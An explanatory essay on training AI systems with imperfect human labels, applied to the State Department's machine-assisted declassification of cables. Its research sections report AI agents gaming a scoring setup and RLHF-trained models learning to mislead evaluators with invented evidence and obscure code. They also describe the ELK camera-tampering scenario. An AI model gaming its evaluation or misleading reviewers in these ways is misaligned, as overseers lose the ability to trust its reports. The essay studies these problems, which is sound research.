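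Experiments can sometimes distinguish between explanations that passive observation can't. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options, learns from the results, and may misperceive them. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the user mistakes 40 per cent of its failures for successes. To the user, the option then seems to succeed 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70 per cent of the time. The user behaves exactly like an unbiased user with an option that really succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user it is.

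Biechy and colleagues then let the observer make an option fail on purpose. An unbiased user soon abandons it, but a user with strong confirmation bias, who dismisses results that contradict a confident belief, keeps choosing it. The observer can therefore distinguish the two with a long enough run of failures. The test doesn't work for every bias, because a user who overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly will respond to forced failures just as an unbiased user does.

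An office would need an experiment that changes who takes the blame. It could pick some borderline files at random and have a senior official take formal responsibility for whatever the reviewer decides. A reviewer who rates harm at 20 would keep the 5 per cent cut-off and continue to withhold all of these files. A reviewer who rates harm at 2 and feared blame would move to a cut-off of 50 per cent and release them. The reviewers would have to believe that the official would take the blame, though, and they may also read less carefully once they are no longer accountable. If releases rose, someone would still have to check the files against the law to find out whether the reviewers had become less fearful or more careless.

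## Systems that know more than the people who label for them

Suppose a declassification reviewer reads a 1975 cable about a dinner with "a friend at the port authority". Nothing in the cable shows who the friend was, so she releases it. But years earlier the agency released a travel claim, which she has never seen, that lists everyone at the dinner. Together, the two documents identify an informant. The agency's language model has processed both and may have enough information to connect them, but the cable is labeled "release" in its training data.

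In most of the earlier examples, the reviewers had at least as much information as the system. Here the system has more, so it could in principle detect when a label is wrong. It might learn the rule the reviewers were trying to apply and apply it better than they do, or it might learn to predict what a reviewer who saw only one page would say.

### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. It predicts what a camera in the room will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted picture people like best. Some sequences keep thieves out. Others let a thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that it still shows one. People can't tell the resulting pictures apart.

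To predict the second picture correctly, the system has to use information about the tampering in its calculations. The report calls this information *latent knowledge*. It affects the system's predictions, but the people looking at the output never see it.

The developer therefore adds a *reporter*, an extra part that uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers, but only for scenes simple enough that they can be sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* puts the system's own information into words. The *human simulator* predicts what a person who saw the video would conclude and answers with that.

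| Is the diamond still there? | Diamond safe | Obvious theft | Theft hidden from the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person would say | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | No | Yes |

The training examples come from the first two columns, where both reporters get every answer right and so have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find.

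Mistakes in the labels make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people answer 1,000 training questions and get 30 wrong, the direct translator disagrees with 30 labels and the human simulator with none. Correcting those 30 labels makes the two fit the data equally well again, but it doesn't make training favour the direct translator. Similarly, an office that corrects the known mistakes in its archive stops rewarding its system for copying them, but the system may still release the 1975 cable because a reviewer would.

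The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions. *ELK prize results* describes one proposal that uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the developer could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might also earn the reward by reacting to an irrelevant difference between the situations.

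Christiano and colleagues wanted training methods that work even in the worst case, so they counted the human simulator as a problem if it could emerge at all. They didn't estimate how likely that was. Language models of the time had a simpler form of the problem. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested them for *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that models give because people often write them, and found that large models were much less truthful than people. The paper predicted that making models bigger would not fix this.

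### A weak teacher and a strong student

To find out which behaviour real models learn, researchers need a model that knows more than its labeller about questions the researchers can already answer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set this up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by replacing the human labeller with a small language model.

They first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with good labels. The result is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

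PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the teacher is right on 60 per cent of questions and the large model trained on correct labels is right on 90 per cent. A student that scores 75 per cent has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copies the teacher perfectly scores 60 per cent and has a PGR of 0, and one that scores 54 per cent has a PGR of −0.2. Because the measure is relative, a student that scores 89 per cent also has a PGR of 0.5 if its teacher scores 88 per cent and the large model trained on correct labels scores 90 per cent.

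Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but the amount depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | PGR with the best additional methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 0.2, and often over 0.5 for the largest students | Nearly 0.8 for the largest student with the smallest teacher |
| Choosing the best chess move | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, over 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Higher, when the researchers trained a chain of models of increasing size |
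| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never over 0.2 | Still far from 1 |

The improvement on the language tasks came from an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the largest student and the smallest teacher, this term raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

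A simplified version shows how this lets the student overrule its teacher. Suppose the teacher's label for a passage is "release", but the student currently favours "withhold". Let q be the student's probability for "withhold", and w the weight the developer puts on the student's own answer. The loss is

−(1 − w) log(1 − q) − w log q,

which is lowest at q = w. With no weight on its own answer, the student moves all the way to "release". With w above one half, it keeps "withhold". The term doesn't check whether the student is right, so it helps only if the student is right more often than the teacher when they disagree. When the two models were close in size, it slightly reduced performance.

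Burns and colleagues also found that students trained in the ordinary way copied some of their teachers' mistakes. The students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, the sign of shared mistakes described earlier. Students much larger than their teachers often improved at first and then got worse, all within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers. With unlimited data, ordinary training should produce perfect copying and a PGR of zero.

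More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This may be because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large one to reproduce. Burns and colleagues warn that this could make their setup too easy, because human mistakes may be much easier for a language model trained on human writing to predict. For example, reviewers who black out every published name are making a mistake that a single rule can describe, so a model might learn it easily.

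The researchers used correct answers to train the teachers, to score the students, and repeatedly while developing their methods, though they set aside about half the language tasks and their largest model for later tests. In the chatbot task, "correct" meant the reply that people had preferred, so the experiment couldn't show whether a student judged replies better than people do. A disclosure office has the teacher's labels and the student but usually lacks the third model, trained on correct answers, so it can't calculate PGR. It would also have to guess when to stop training and how much weight to give the student's own answers.

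### Weak teachers since 2023

Later experiments confirmed that students can be more accurate than their teachers, but in some conditions the students did worse. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs altered in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 alterations, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than the teacher. A system may face a similar problem if its reviewers learned their job on typed cables and now label chat messages.

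Jeon and colleagues' solution is to use several teachers and let the student learn how much weight to give each, starting with examples on which all the teachers agree. On unfamiliar data, this did over 30 per cent better than the alternatives they tried. The student usually gave most weight to the best teacher, although it never saw the correct answers. But most of their teachers differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, whereas reviewers in one office share habits, and a student that started with the cases they agree on would learn those habits first.

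Theory suggests similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the teacher must be fairly accurate and its confidence must match how often it is right. It also warns against training the student on the teacher's labels for too long. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes a way to decide which of a teacher's labels to trust. It describes a persistent gap in earlier work between students with weak teachers and models trained on correct labels.

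*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic nearly closed the gap on one task, predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which found a method with a PGR of 0.97 after five days and about $18,000 of computing.

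It is less clear how far this result extends. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths and 0.47 on checking code. Their second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made code results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that this was partly because of how they got predictions from the larger model.

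The agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and each time receive a PGR score that depended on those answers. Some exploited the setup. On the maths task, one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. An office without correct answers could not have run this search, and it would not have noticed that the second-best method harmed performance on code.

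### Training a system to win approval

The labels in an office's archive are older than the system, so the system can't have influenced them. It can influence new labels if the office has reviewers approve or reject its recommendations and rewards it for their approval. Developers train most chatbots partly in this way, usually with a second model, a *reward model*, that predicts what people would approve. A system trained on approval can get more reward by being right more often or by becoming more convincing.

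*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions to judge the answers, and ten students who could program to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly. They judged work from both before and after the training, without knowing which was which.

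For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on simple tests.

| Before and after training | Reading, first reward | Reading, second reward | Programming |
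|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the share of work evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. On the reading task with the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the passages and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for correct answers, it gave more of them and misled evaluators much less often, so the problem seems to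 be the reward.

These were small models by today's standards, and three minutes is little time for a passage of several thousand words. More careful evaluators would probably do better, though the experiment doesn't show by how much. But disclosure reviewers often work quickly too, and they may check a recommendation less thoroughly than a page they decide on themselves.

The researchers had correct answers, from readers with no time limit and from full sets of program tests, so they could see that the models had become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. An office that tracked only approval would mistake the same change for progress. Suppose its system is right on 60 per cent of recommendations both before and after training, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the right ones. If they approve 41 per cent of the wrong ones before training and 65 per cent after, as in the reading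 task, total approval rises from about 70 to 80 per cent.

The earlier formula for correcting such a score, θ = (r − α) / (s − α), doesn't help if the office measured α, the chance that a reviewer approves a wrong answer, before the training. It then gives (0.80 − 0.41) / (0.90 − 0.41), or about 80 per cent accuracy, when the true accuracy is still 60 per cent. The office would have to measure α again after every round of training, which requires correct answers to a new sample of recommendations.

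### Labels chosen for consistency

If human labels hold a capable model back, a developer could try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label the training examples themselves. Their method searches for a set of labels that fit together, on the theory that a pretrained model already has concepts such as "true" and "harmful" and only needs to apply one of them consistently. It gives each set of labels the score

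a × (sum over examples of log P(label | example, all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a label after seeing all the others, and a sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can recognise. On its own, it could reward giving every example the same label. The second part discourages this by counting logical contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

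The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the result if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a worse result to avoid getting stuck. It can also return to earlier examples and change their labels.

The researchers then trained models on these labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources.

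| Accuracy on new examples | Benchmark labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels chosen for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (questions from *TruthfulQA*) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On these tasks, training a model on its own labels worked almost as well as training it on correct ones. Before this training, the models often did no better than guessing. The blog posts are the clearest case of a model having knowledge that its labellers lack, because five people who tried the task were right only about 60 per cent of the time. The result on *TruthfulQA* also suggests that a model can contain the information needed to reject a common falsehood without using it by default.

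The researchers knew the correct answers to all three tasks and used them to score the results. Their comparison with human labels is harder to interpret. On the task of choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies, training on the model's consistent labels gave 68.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.5 per cent for labels from individual people. But the "correct" reply was the one that most of four people had chosen, so these figures measure agreement with a majority. The researchers also trained two chat assistants, one with human labels and one without, which performed equally well on average. Another reward model scored them, so the test did not establish which assistant was right more often.

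Wen and colleagues (2025) also designed a task on which the method should fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. It did no better than guessing. The model does not associate mentioning the sun with good poems, so no amount of consistency in its judgments could reveal the preference. They describe such a concept as not *salient* to the model.

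A legal exemption may have the same problem. In the earlier privacy example, the labels "names a person" and "names nobody" would also form a consistent set, and that pattern might be much easier for a model to recognise than an unwarranted invasion of privacy.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of related methods for this weakness. They didn't test the algorithm just described, but they included one that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. When the task was to judge whether public statements by politicians and others were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. When a prompt for a maths problem mentioned that someone agreed with one of the solutions, most methods' accuracy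 fell by more than 10 points. In a disclosure archive, an old "SECRET" stamp might distract a model in the same way.

The methods also had trouble when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, which matters for disclosure because exempt passages are often rare. One test was to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. The methods also gave answers to political questions with about as much confidence as answers to maths problems, although the political statements were opinions with no correct answer. An office would want low confidence on such cases so that it could send them to a senior official.

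Canavan and colleagues also tried the strategy Christiano and colleagues had begun with, training on easy questions with known answers in the hope that the result would extend to hard ones. They trained a simple classifier on a large model's internal calculations, using statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 on the malicious commands, better than any unsupervised method. But with a smaller model it scored only 0.67, and its answers to factual questions also tracked political leaning.

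Canavan and colleagues could detect all these failures because they had correct answers for the test examples. They warn that in real use, without such answers, a method could fail unnoticed until it causes serious harm. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes a theoretical argument that these methods succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produced the data. An office can't confirm that its model meets this condition by checking whether the labels are consistent.

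### Helping the labeller

Another approach improves the labels by giving reviewers some of the information the system has. A *critique* is a model's comment on a possible mistake in an answer. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Both methods rely on the hope that checking a mistake someone has pointed out is easier than finding it unaided, and that a false argument is harder to defend when an opponent is looking for its flaws.

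The best-known evidence for debate is from 2024, when Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue about questions on long passages that the judges could not read in full. Scored against known answers, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without help. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used questions from the same collection and found that an argument for one side made people worse at judging. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but an office that shows reviewers only a system's case for its own recommendation is closer to the second.

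Results for critiques in 2026 were less promising. Before handing the problem to AI agents, Anthropic's researchers tuned four methods, one of which trained the strong student to write critiques for its weak teacher. None of the four had a PGR above 0.23 on the chatbot task, again measured against known answers. The teacher was a very small model and may not have been able to make much use of a critique. A trained reviewer could probably make better use of one, but this experiment doesn't show that. Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out that most research on assisted labelling hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading mistakes, the kind reviewers most need help with.

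A critique is most useful when it gives the reviewer something to check. For the 1975 cable, a model's critique could cite an old travel claim that lists the dinner guests. The reviewer can open the claim, see the names and change her label to "withhold". Once she has that fact, a system that predicts her decision and one that reports what it knows would give the same answer. If the claim describes a different dinner, she can see that the critique is wrong.

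If a model instead argues that releasing the cable would anger an ally, the reviewer has nothing to look up. She may be more confident after reading a good argument on each side, but neither she nor the office can tell whether her decision has improved. If the office rewards the model whenever she accepts its argument, it trains the model to win her approval.

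## Government disclosure review: what the agencies measured

The US State Department uses a model trained on its reviewers' past decisions to help declassify its cables, the formal messages between Washington and its embassies. Under an executive order, classified records of lasting historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless the agency claims an exemption, so the department has to review a full year's cables every year. Jeffery Charlston, who runs the review programme, put the load at over 100,000 cables a year in the magazine Perspectives on History (2023) and expected it to pass 650,000 by 2030.

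Reviewers used to open each cable and click "declassify" or "exempt". Eric Stein, then the official in charge of the department's records, noticed that they declassified 98 to 99 per cent of what they read, and wondered why the job took so many people. He explained this to a federal advisory committee in September 2023. The transcript, OGIS's *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), is unusually frank about what the department assumed and what it didn't check. (OGIS is the Office of Government Information Services, and FOIA is the Freedom of Information Act.)

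### How the model sorts cables

In October 2022 five data scientists began a three-month pilot. They trained a model on decisions reviewers made in 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it against the same office's 2022 decisions about cables from 1997. Charlston writes that they adjusted the software "to mimic human review results", so the target was the decision a reviewer would make. Stein told the committee that the department had assumed its past reviews were perfect, "which is of course a risk because nothing's perfect".

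The model scores each cable from 0 to 1. A low score means the cable resembles those reviewers declassified, and a high score means it resembles those they exempted. In the department's explanation, the model marks cables that score below 0.10 for declassification and those that score above 0.90 as exempt, and a person reviews the rest.

The actual test used a stricter lower threshold of 0.01, according to the results table in the State Department's slides, *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023). At that threshold, the cable that scored 0.05 would have gone to a reviewer. If the scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.10 could let through cables with up to a 10% chance that reviewers would exempt them, while 0.01 would limit that chance to 1%.

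### The test on the 1997 cables

The slides give the number of matches and conflicts for the cables the model decided. They also give the share of the whole test set that reviewers had exempted, 3.47 per cent, so readers can roughly estimate the makeup of the undecided cables.

| 1997 cables | Reviewers declassified | Reviewers exempted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: declassify | 48,361 | 346 | 48,707 |
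| Model: undecided | about 26,800 | about 1,640 | 28,433 |
| Model: exempt | 164 | 719 | 883 |
| Total | about 75,300 | about 2,700 | 78,023 |

The model's declassify decisions matched the reviewers' 99.29 per cent of the time, and its exempt decisions matched 81.43 per cent. These figures are agreement rates, although Charlston called them the share of decisions that were "correct". The combined agreement rate was 98.97 per cent, which appears on the slides as "accuracy".

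The department reported beside that figure that declassifying every cable without reading it would have matched the reviewers' decisions 96.53 per cent of the time. That percentage covers all 78,023 cables, including the hard ones that the model passed to people, while the model's covers only the 49,590 it decided. Declassifying all of those 49,590 would have matched the reviewers 97.85 per cent of the time, so the model's lead was 1.1 percentage points.

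Officials have quoted several figures for the pilot. Giorleny Altamirano Rayo, the department's chief data scientist, told the committee that agreement with reviewers was around 96 per cent, and Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing* repeated the number. The closest match on her slide is the 96.53 per cent for releasing everything, so she may have read out the wrong line. The department's 2023 report on its FOIA work gave a range of 97 to 99 per cent. A month after the committee meeting, according to ExecutiveGov, Stein spoke of 97 per cent accuracy and added that some of the other 3 per cent were problems with the data. The department eventually declassified about 98 per cent of the 1998 cables, so a rule that releases everything would score about 98 per cent on them, and a listener could not tell from any of the quoted figures whether the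 model had learned anything.

The table shows that reviewers had exempted 0.7 per cent of the cables in the model's declassify pile, about 6 per cent of those in the undecided pile and 81 per cent of those in the exempt pile. People who read only the undecided and exempt piles, 38 per cent of all the cables, would have seen about 87 per cent of the cables that reviewers had exempted. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, is 0.73 on the cables the model decided, compared with 0.16 for the lawyers in the Verizon case. The 0.73 figure leaves out the undecided cables, which were the hardest for the model to classify.

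The other 13 per cent are the 346 cables that reviewers had exempted and the model would have declassified. They are about one in eight of the cables the reviewers thought needed protection, but less than 1 per cent of the 48,707 cables in the declassify pile. An agency worried about leaks would want the first figure, which the slides don't give.

Among the cables it decided, the model exempted 883 and the reviewers had exempted 1,065, so the model was slightly more willing to release cables than they were. Charlston, however, described it as overprotective by design, because almost a fifth of its exempt decisions conflicted with the reviewers'. The caution in the design comes from the threshold of 0.01, which sends thousands of doubtful cables to a person, and from a rule that people check every exemption. The match rate on exempt cables is low partly because they are rare, so even a few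 mistaken exemptions make up a large share of them.

### What the conflicts could show

The data scientists asked the reviewers to reconsider the 1997 cables on which the model and the earlier human decision conflicted. David Kirby, who managed the department's electronic archive, told the committee that in many cases the reviewers now agreed with the model rather than the earlier human decision. He suggested that the model's error rate might be lower than the reviewers' own.

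He could be right, and this is the best evidence that the model did more than repeat individual reviewers' mistakes. As with Goldberg's psychologists, a formula fitted to many decisions may be more consistent than any of the people who made them. But Kirby gave no count, and the reviewers apparently knew which answer came from the model. The exercise also could not lower the model's score, because each of the 510 conflicts that people re-examined could only be decided in the model's favour or stay as it was. The model and the earlier reviewer agreed on the other 49,080 cables, so nobody re-examined those, and any mistake both had made was still counted as correct.

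### Two human checks on the 1998 cables

After testing, the department began using the model on 121,536 cables from 1998. The model marked 72,891 for declassification and 1,427 as exempt, and left 47,218 undecided. It took about 20 minutes to score the cables, compared with a year of reading for Charlston's staff. Charlston thought the model's uncertainty was reasonable, since experts might also have disagreed about many of the undecided cables in the 1997 test. Others contained information belonging to another agency, which made them hard for the software to classify.

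No human decisions existed yet for the 1998 cables, so the department had reviewers read all 1,427 that the model had exempted and a random sample of those it had marked for declassification. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024), a poster by the department's own data team, reports the results. The data scientists retrained the model on the reviewers' answers. The retrained model marked 91 per cent of the cables for declassification and 1 per cent as exempt, leaving only 8 per cent uncertain. Reviewers then did a second check.

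| | Cables checked | Expected agreement | Actual agreement | Disagreements (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check, marked declassify | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 1 or 2 |
| First check, marked exempt | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% | 187 |
| Second check, marked declassify | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 10 |
| Second check, marked exempt | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% | 170 |

In the last row, reviewers wanted to release 170 cables that the model had exempted. Stehle and colleagues attribute the low figure to a misinterpretation of the declassification guidance and report that the department resolved it by "reinforcing policy with the reviewers".

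A gap of 27 points on 405 cables is too large to be due to chance, but the check could not show who was wrong. The reviewers in the second check may have misread the guidance, as the remedy implies. Or the reviewers in the first check may have misread it, in which case the model had just learned their mistake and the second group was right to disagree with it. The guidance may also have been unclear, in which case many of the 170 cables could reasonably have been decided either way.

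Someone with authority over the guidance could have settled this by ruling on the 170 cables without knowing which answer was the model's, as Oot did with the disputed documents in the Verizon study. The poster reports neither such a ruling nor a later agreement rate. Reminding reviewers of the policy will tend to raise agreement whether or not the model had the policy right. To reach the expected 85 per cent, reviewers would have had to accept about 109 exemptions they had first rejected. Those changes would have prevented the mistaken release of sensitive cables if the model was right, but would have withheld cables the public should have had if it was wrong.

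The benchmark for these checks was also an agreement rate, the "expected" rate at which the model had matched earlier decisions. A result below it prompted an investigation, while a higher one looked like good news. In the first check, reviewers objected to only one or two of the 1,587 cables marked for declassification, compared with about 11 expected at the 1997 rate. The 1998 cables may have been easier to classify. The reviewers may also have deferred to the model, since Kirby said that the software sorts the cables into piles before a reviewer first looks at them.

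In the end, people decided about 20 per cent of the 1998 cables, including every exemption, and the department accepted the model's decision to declassify the other 80 per cent, roughly 97,000 cables. If reviewers would have exempted 0.5 per cent of those, as in the second check, about 490 cables went through that a person would have stopped. The sample contained only about ten such cases, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 230 to 880. The department exempted about 2,400 cables in all. (A declassified cable isn't necessarily public yet, since "declassified" here means only that the State Department itself has no objection.)

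### How good are the labels?

Every figure so far treats a reviewer's decision as the target. The best independent evidence on such decisions dates from 2006, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the government's classification system, audited records that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant*, 24 per cent of the withdrawals in the sample were clearly inappropriate and another 12 per cent were questionable. The office's director, William Leonard, observed that trained classifiers with access to the latest guides had been clearly right only 64 per cent of the time.

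However, that figure shouldn't be applied to the State Department's cables. The audit covered records that agencies had deliberately withdrawn from public access, which is a more unusual and probably more error-prone task than a routine review after 25 years. It also examined only withholding, so it didn't measure how often agencies had wrongly left sensitive records open.

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel hears appeals against refusals to declassify. In its first two decades, it released at least some of the disputed text in well over half the documents it decided, even though the agency had usually already reconsidered its decision once. But requesters choose what to appeal, and they have most reason to persist when a refusal looks weak. A partial release may also amount to only a few lines, or reflect the passing of several more years. As with the appeals at TREC,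 contested decisions can often be reversed even when errors are rare overall. Nobody appeals a release, so the panel's record can only reveal mistakes in withholding text.

Even so, appeal rulings are valuable as labels because they come from someone other than the office that made the first decision. At the committee meeting, Lauren Harper of the National Security Archive, a group that requests and publishes government records, asked whether the department's new FOIA project learned from decisions that requesters had contested. Stein said it didn't yet, but that doing so would be a great idea.

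Researchers outside government have looked for doubtful decisions by checking where a model disagrees with them. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) trained a combination of seven classifiers on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. The classifiers predicted the mark that officials had originally put on each cable, such as "secret" or "unclassified", from information available before the cable was sent, including its text, subject and sender. The system could find 90 per cent of the classified cables while wrongly flagging fewer than 11 per cent of the others. Among its mistakes, the researchers found many cables that officials seemed to have overclassified and many that they seemed to have underclassified.

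This works for lapses, because a cable about military plans marked "unclassified" stands out against thousands of similar ones marked "secret". It can't find habits, because the system learns those too. The same limit applies to History Lab (2025), a project led by Souza's co-author Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University. The project reports 93 per cent accuracy in predicting classification, and its team hopes to use the model to spot documents that the government is keeping secret unnecessarily.

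Souza and colleagues were also judging the original marks, which don't show whether a cable is still sensitive 25 years later. They pointed out that nobody had run a controlled experiment on whether officials agree about what to classify. The most direct evidence about the 1995 and 1996 decisions that trained the State Department's model is still two things the department found by accident. Reviewers agreed with the model over their predecessors, and 170 exemptions failed a check.

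### Why reviewers might lean towards withholding

Reviewers' incentives suggest that some of their mistakes are not random, and training on 300,000 cables would average out most of only the random ones. Jason Baron, a professor at the University of Maryland and a member of the committee, told Stein that a 2 per cent error rate on a million documents means 20,000 errors. He asked what Stein would tell a deputy secretary when one of those errors became the Washington Post's story of the day. Stein replied that this could always happen, and asked whether the department should therefore release nothing.

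A wrongly withheld cable can't lead to a story like that. The rules allow sanctions for classifying information without justification, but Leonard, whose office found so many bad withdrawals in 2006, said these and the other existing remedies "just haven't been used". Besides fear of blame, Souza and colleagues mention another possible motive, which the sociologist Max Weber described a century ago: officials who keep their knowledge to themselves are harder to criticise.

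Reviewers also face pressure to release cables. The law favours release after 25 years, and Stehle and colleagues describe failing to finish the review by the end of the year as a national security risk. An office with that deadline can't exempt cables freely, and its reviewers release about 98 per cent of them. Any lean towards secrecy is therefore confined to a few thousand cables a year. Outsiders can't inspect the contents of those cables, which are also the only examples from which the model learns what an exemption looks like.

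Having people check every exemption should catch some needless secrecy, and in the first check reviewers rejected 187 of the model's 1,427 exemptions. But these reviewers work in the same office and face the same incentives. FOIA work has no date after which release becomes the default, so a model trained on past redactions would probably inherit a stronger lean toward withholding. Stein acknowledged that the public fears a model that redacts everything, and in 2023 he said the technology wasn't ready to make redactions beyond simple ones such as names and email addresses.

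### The programme since 2023

By June 2024 the model had processed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's slides, *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department was adapting the model to memos and other files, trying to make it better at recognising cables that another agency must see, and designing a dashboard to monitor it. The department had also begun to post declassified cables on its website every month. The slides list "more consistent declassification decisions" among the results, which is plausible.

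Little later information is public. The State Department mentions the "use of emerging technologies" in its FOIA report for the year to March 2025, during which it also reorganised the bureau responsible. It doesn't seem to have published agreement rates for any cables after those from 1998. PRIA's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025) records that the historians' advisory committee, which had received regular briefings on declassification, cancelled its September and December 2025 meetings. These informed outsiders therefore had fewer chances to ask questions.

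Meanwhile the standard has moved. Agencies that find State Department information in their own old files normally have to refer it to the department before releasing it. Powers (2026), in *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver*, told them in June that they could now skip this step for most records from 2006 and earlier. Exceptions include confidential sources, members of royal families, candid remarks by foreign officials, and nuclear negotiations. The memo describes the waiver as more expansive than earlier ones. ISOO's *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026) put it into effect across the government on 9 July. (ISOO is the Information Security Oversight Office.)

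The waiver suggests that the department now considers much of this material less sensitive than it once did, although it doesn't directly govern how the department reviews its own cables. The labels from 2020 to 2022 still reflect the older view. A model trained on those labels could keep exempting cables for reasons the department has dropped, and a test against the same labels would count those exemptions as correct. The second check shows that newer decisions can also introduce errors, since retraining on them teaches the model the newest reviewers' misunderstandings.

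### The redaction pilots of 2026

Other agencies have gone further than Stein thought possible in 2023. Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, drawing on reporting by The Washington Post, describes a plan by US Customs and Border Protection to have Google's AI recommend what staff should black out in records requested under FOIA. Employees review the recommendations, and requesters are promised "accurate and complete" information. The agency's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, expected to use AI on more than 10 per cent of its requests, or about 100,000 to 140,000, by the end of September 2026. The Interior Department uses a Microsoft tool to redact material that may be privileged, and the Justice Department has a tool for redacting video.

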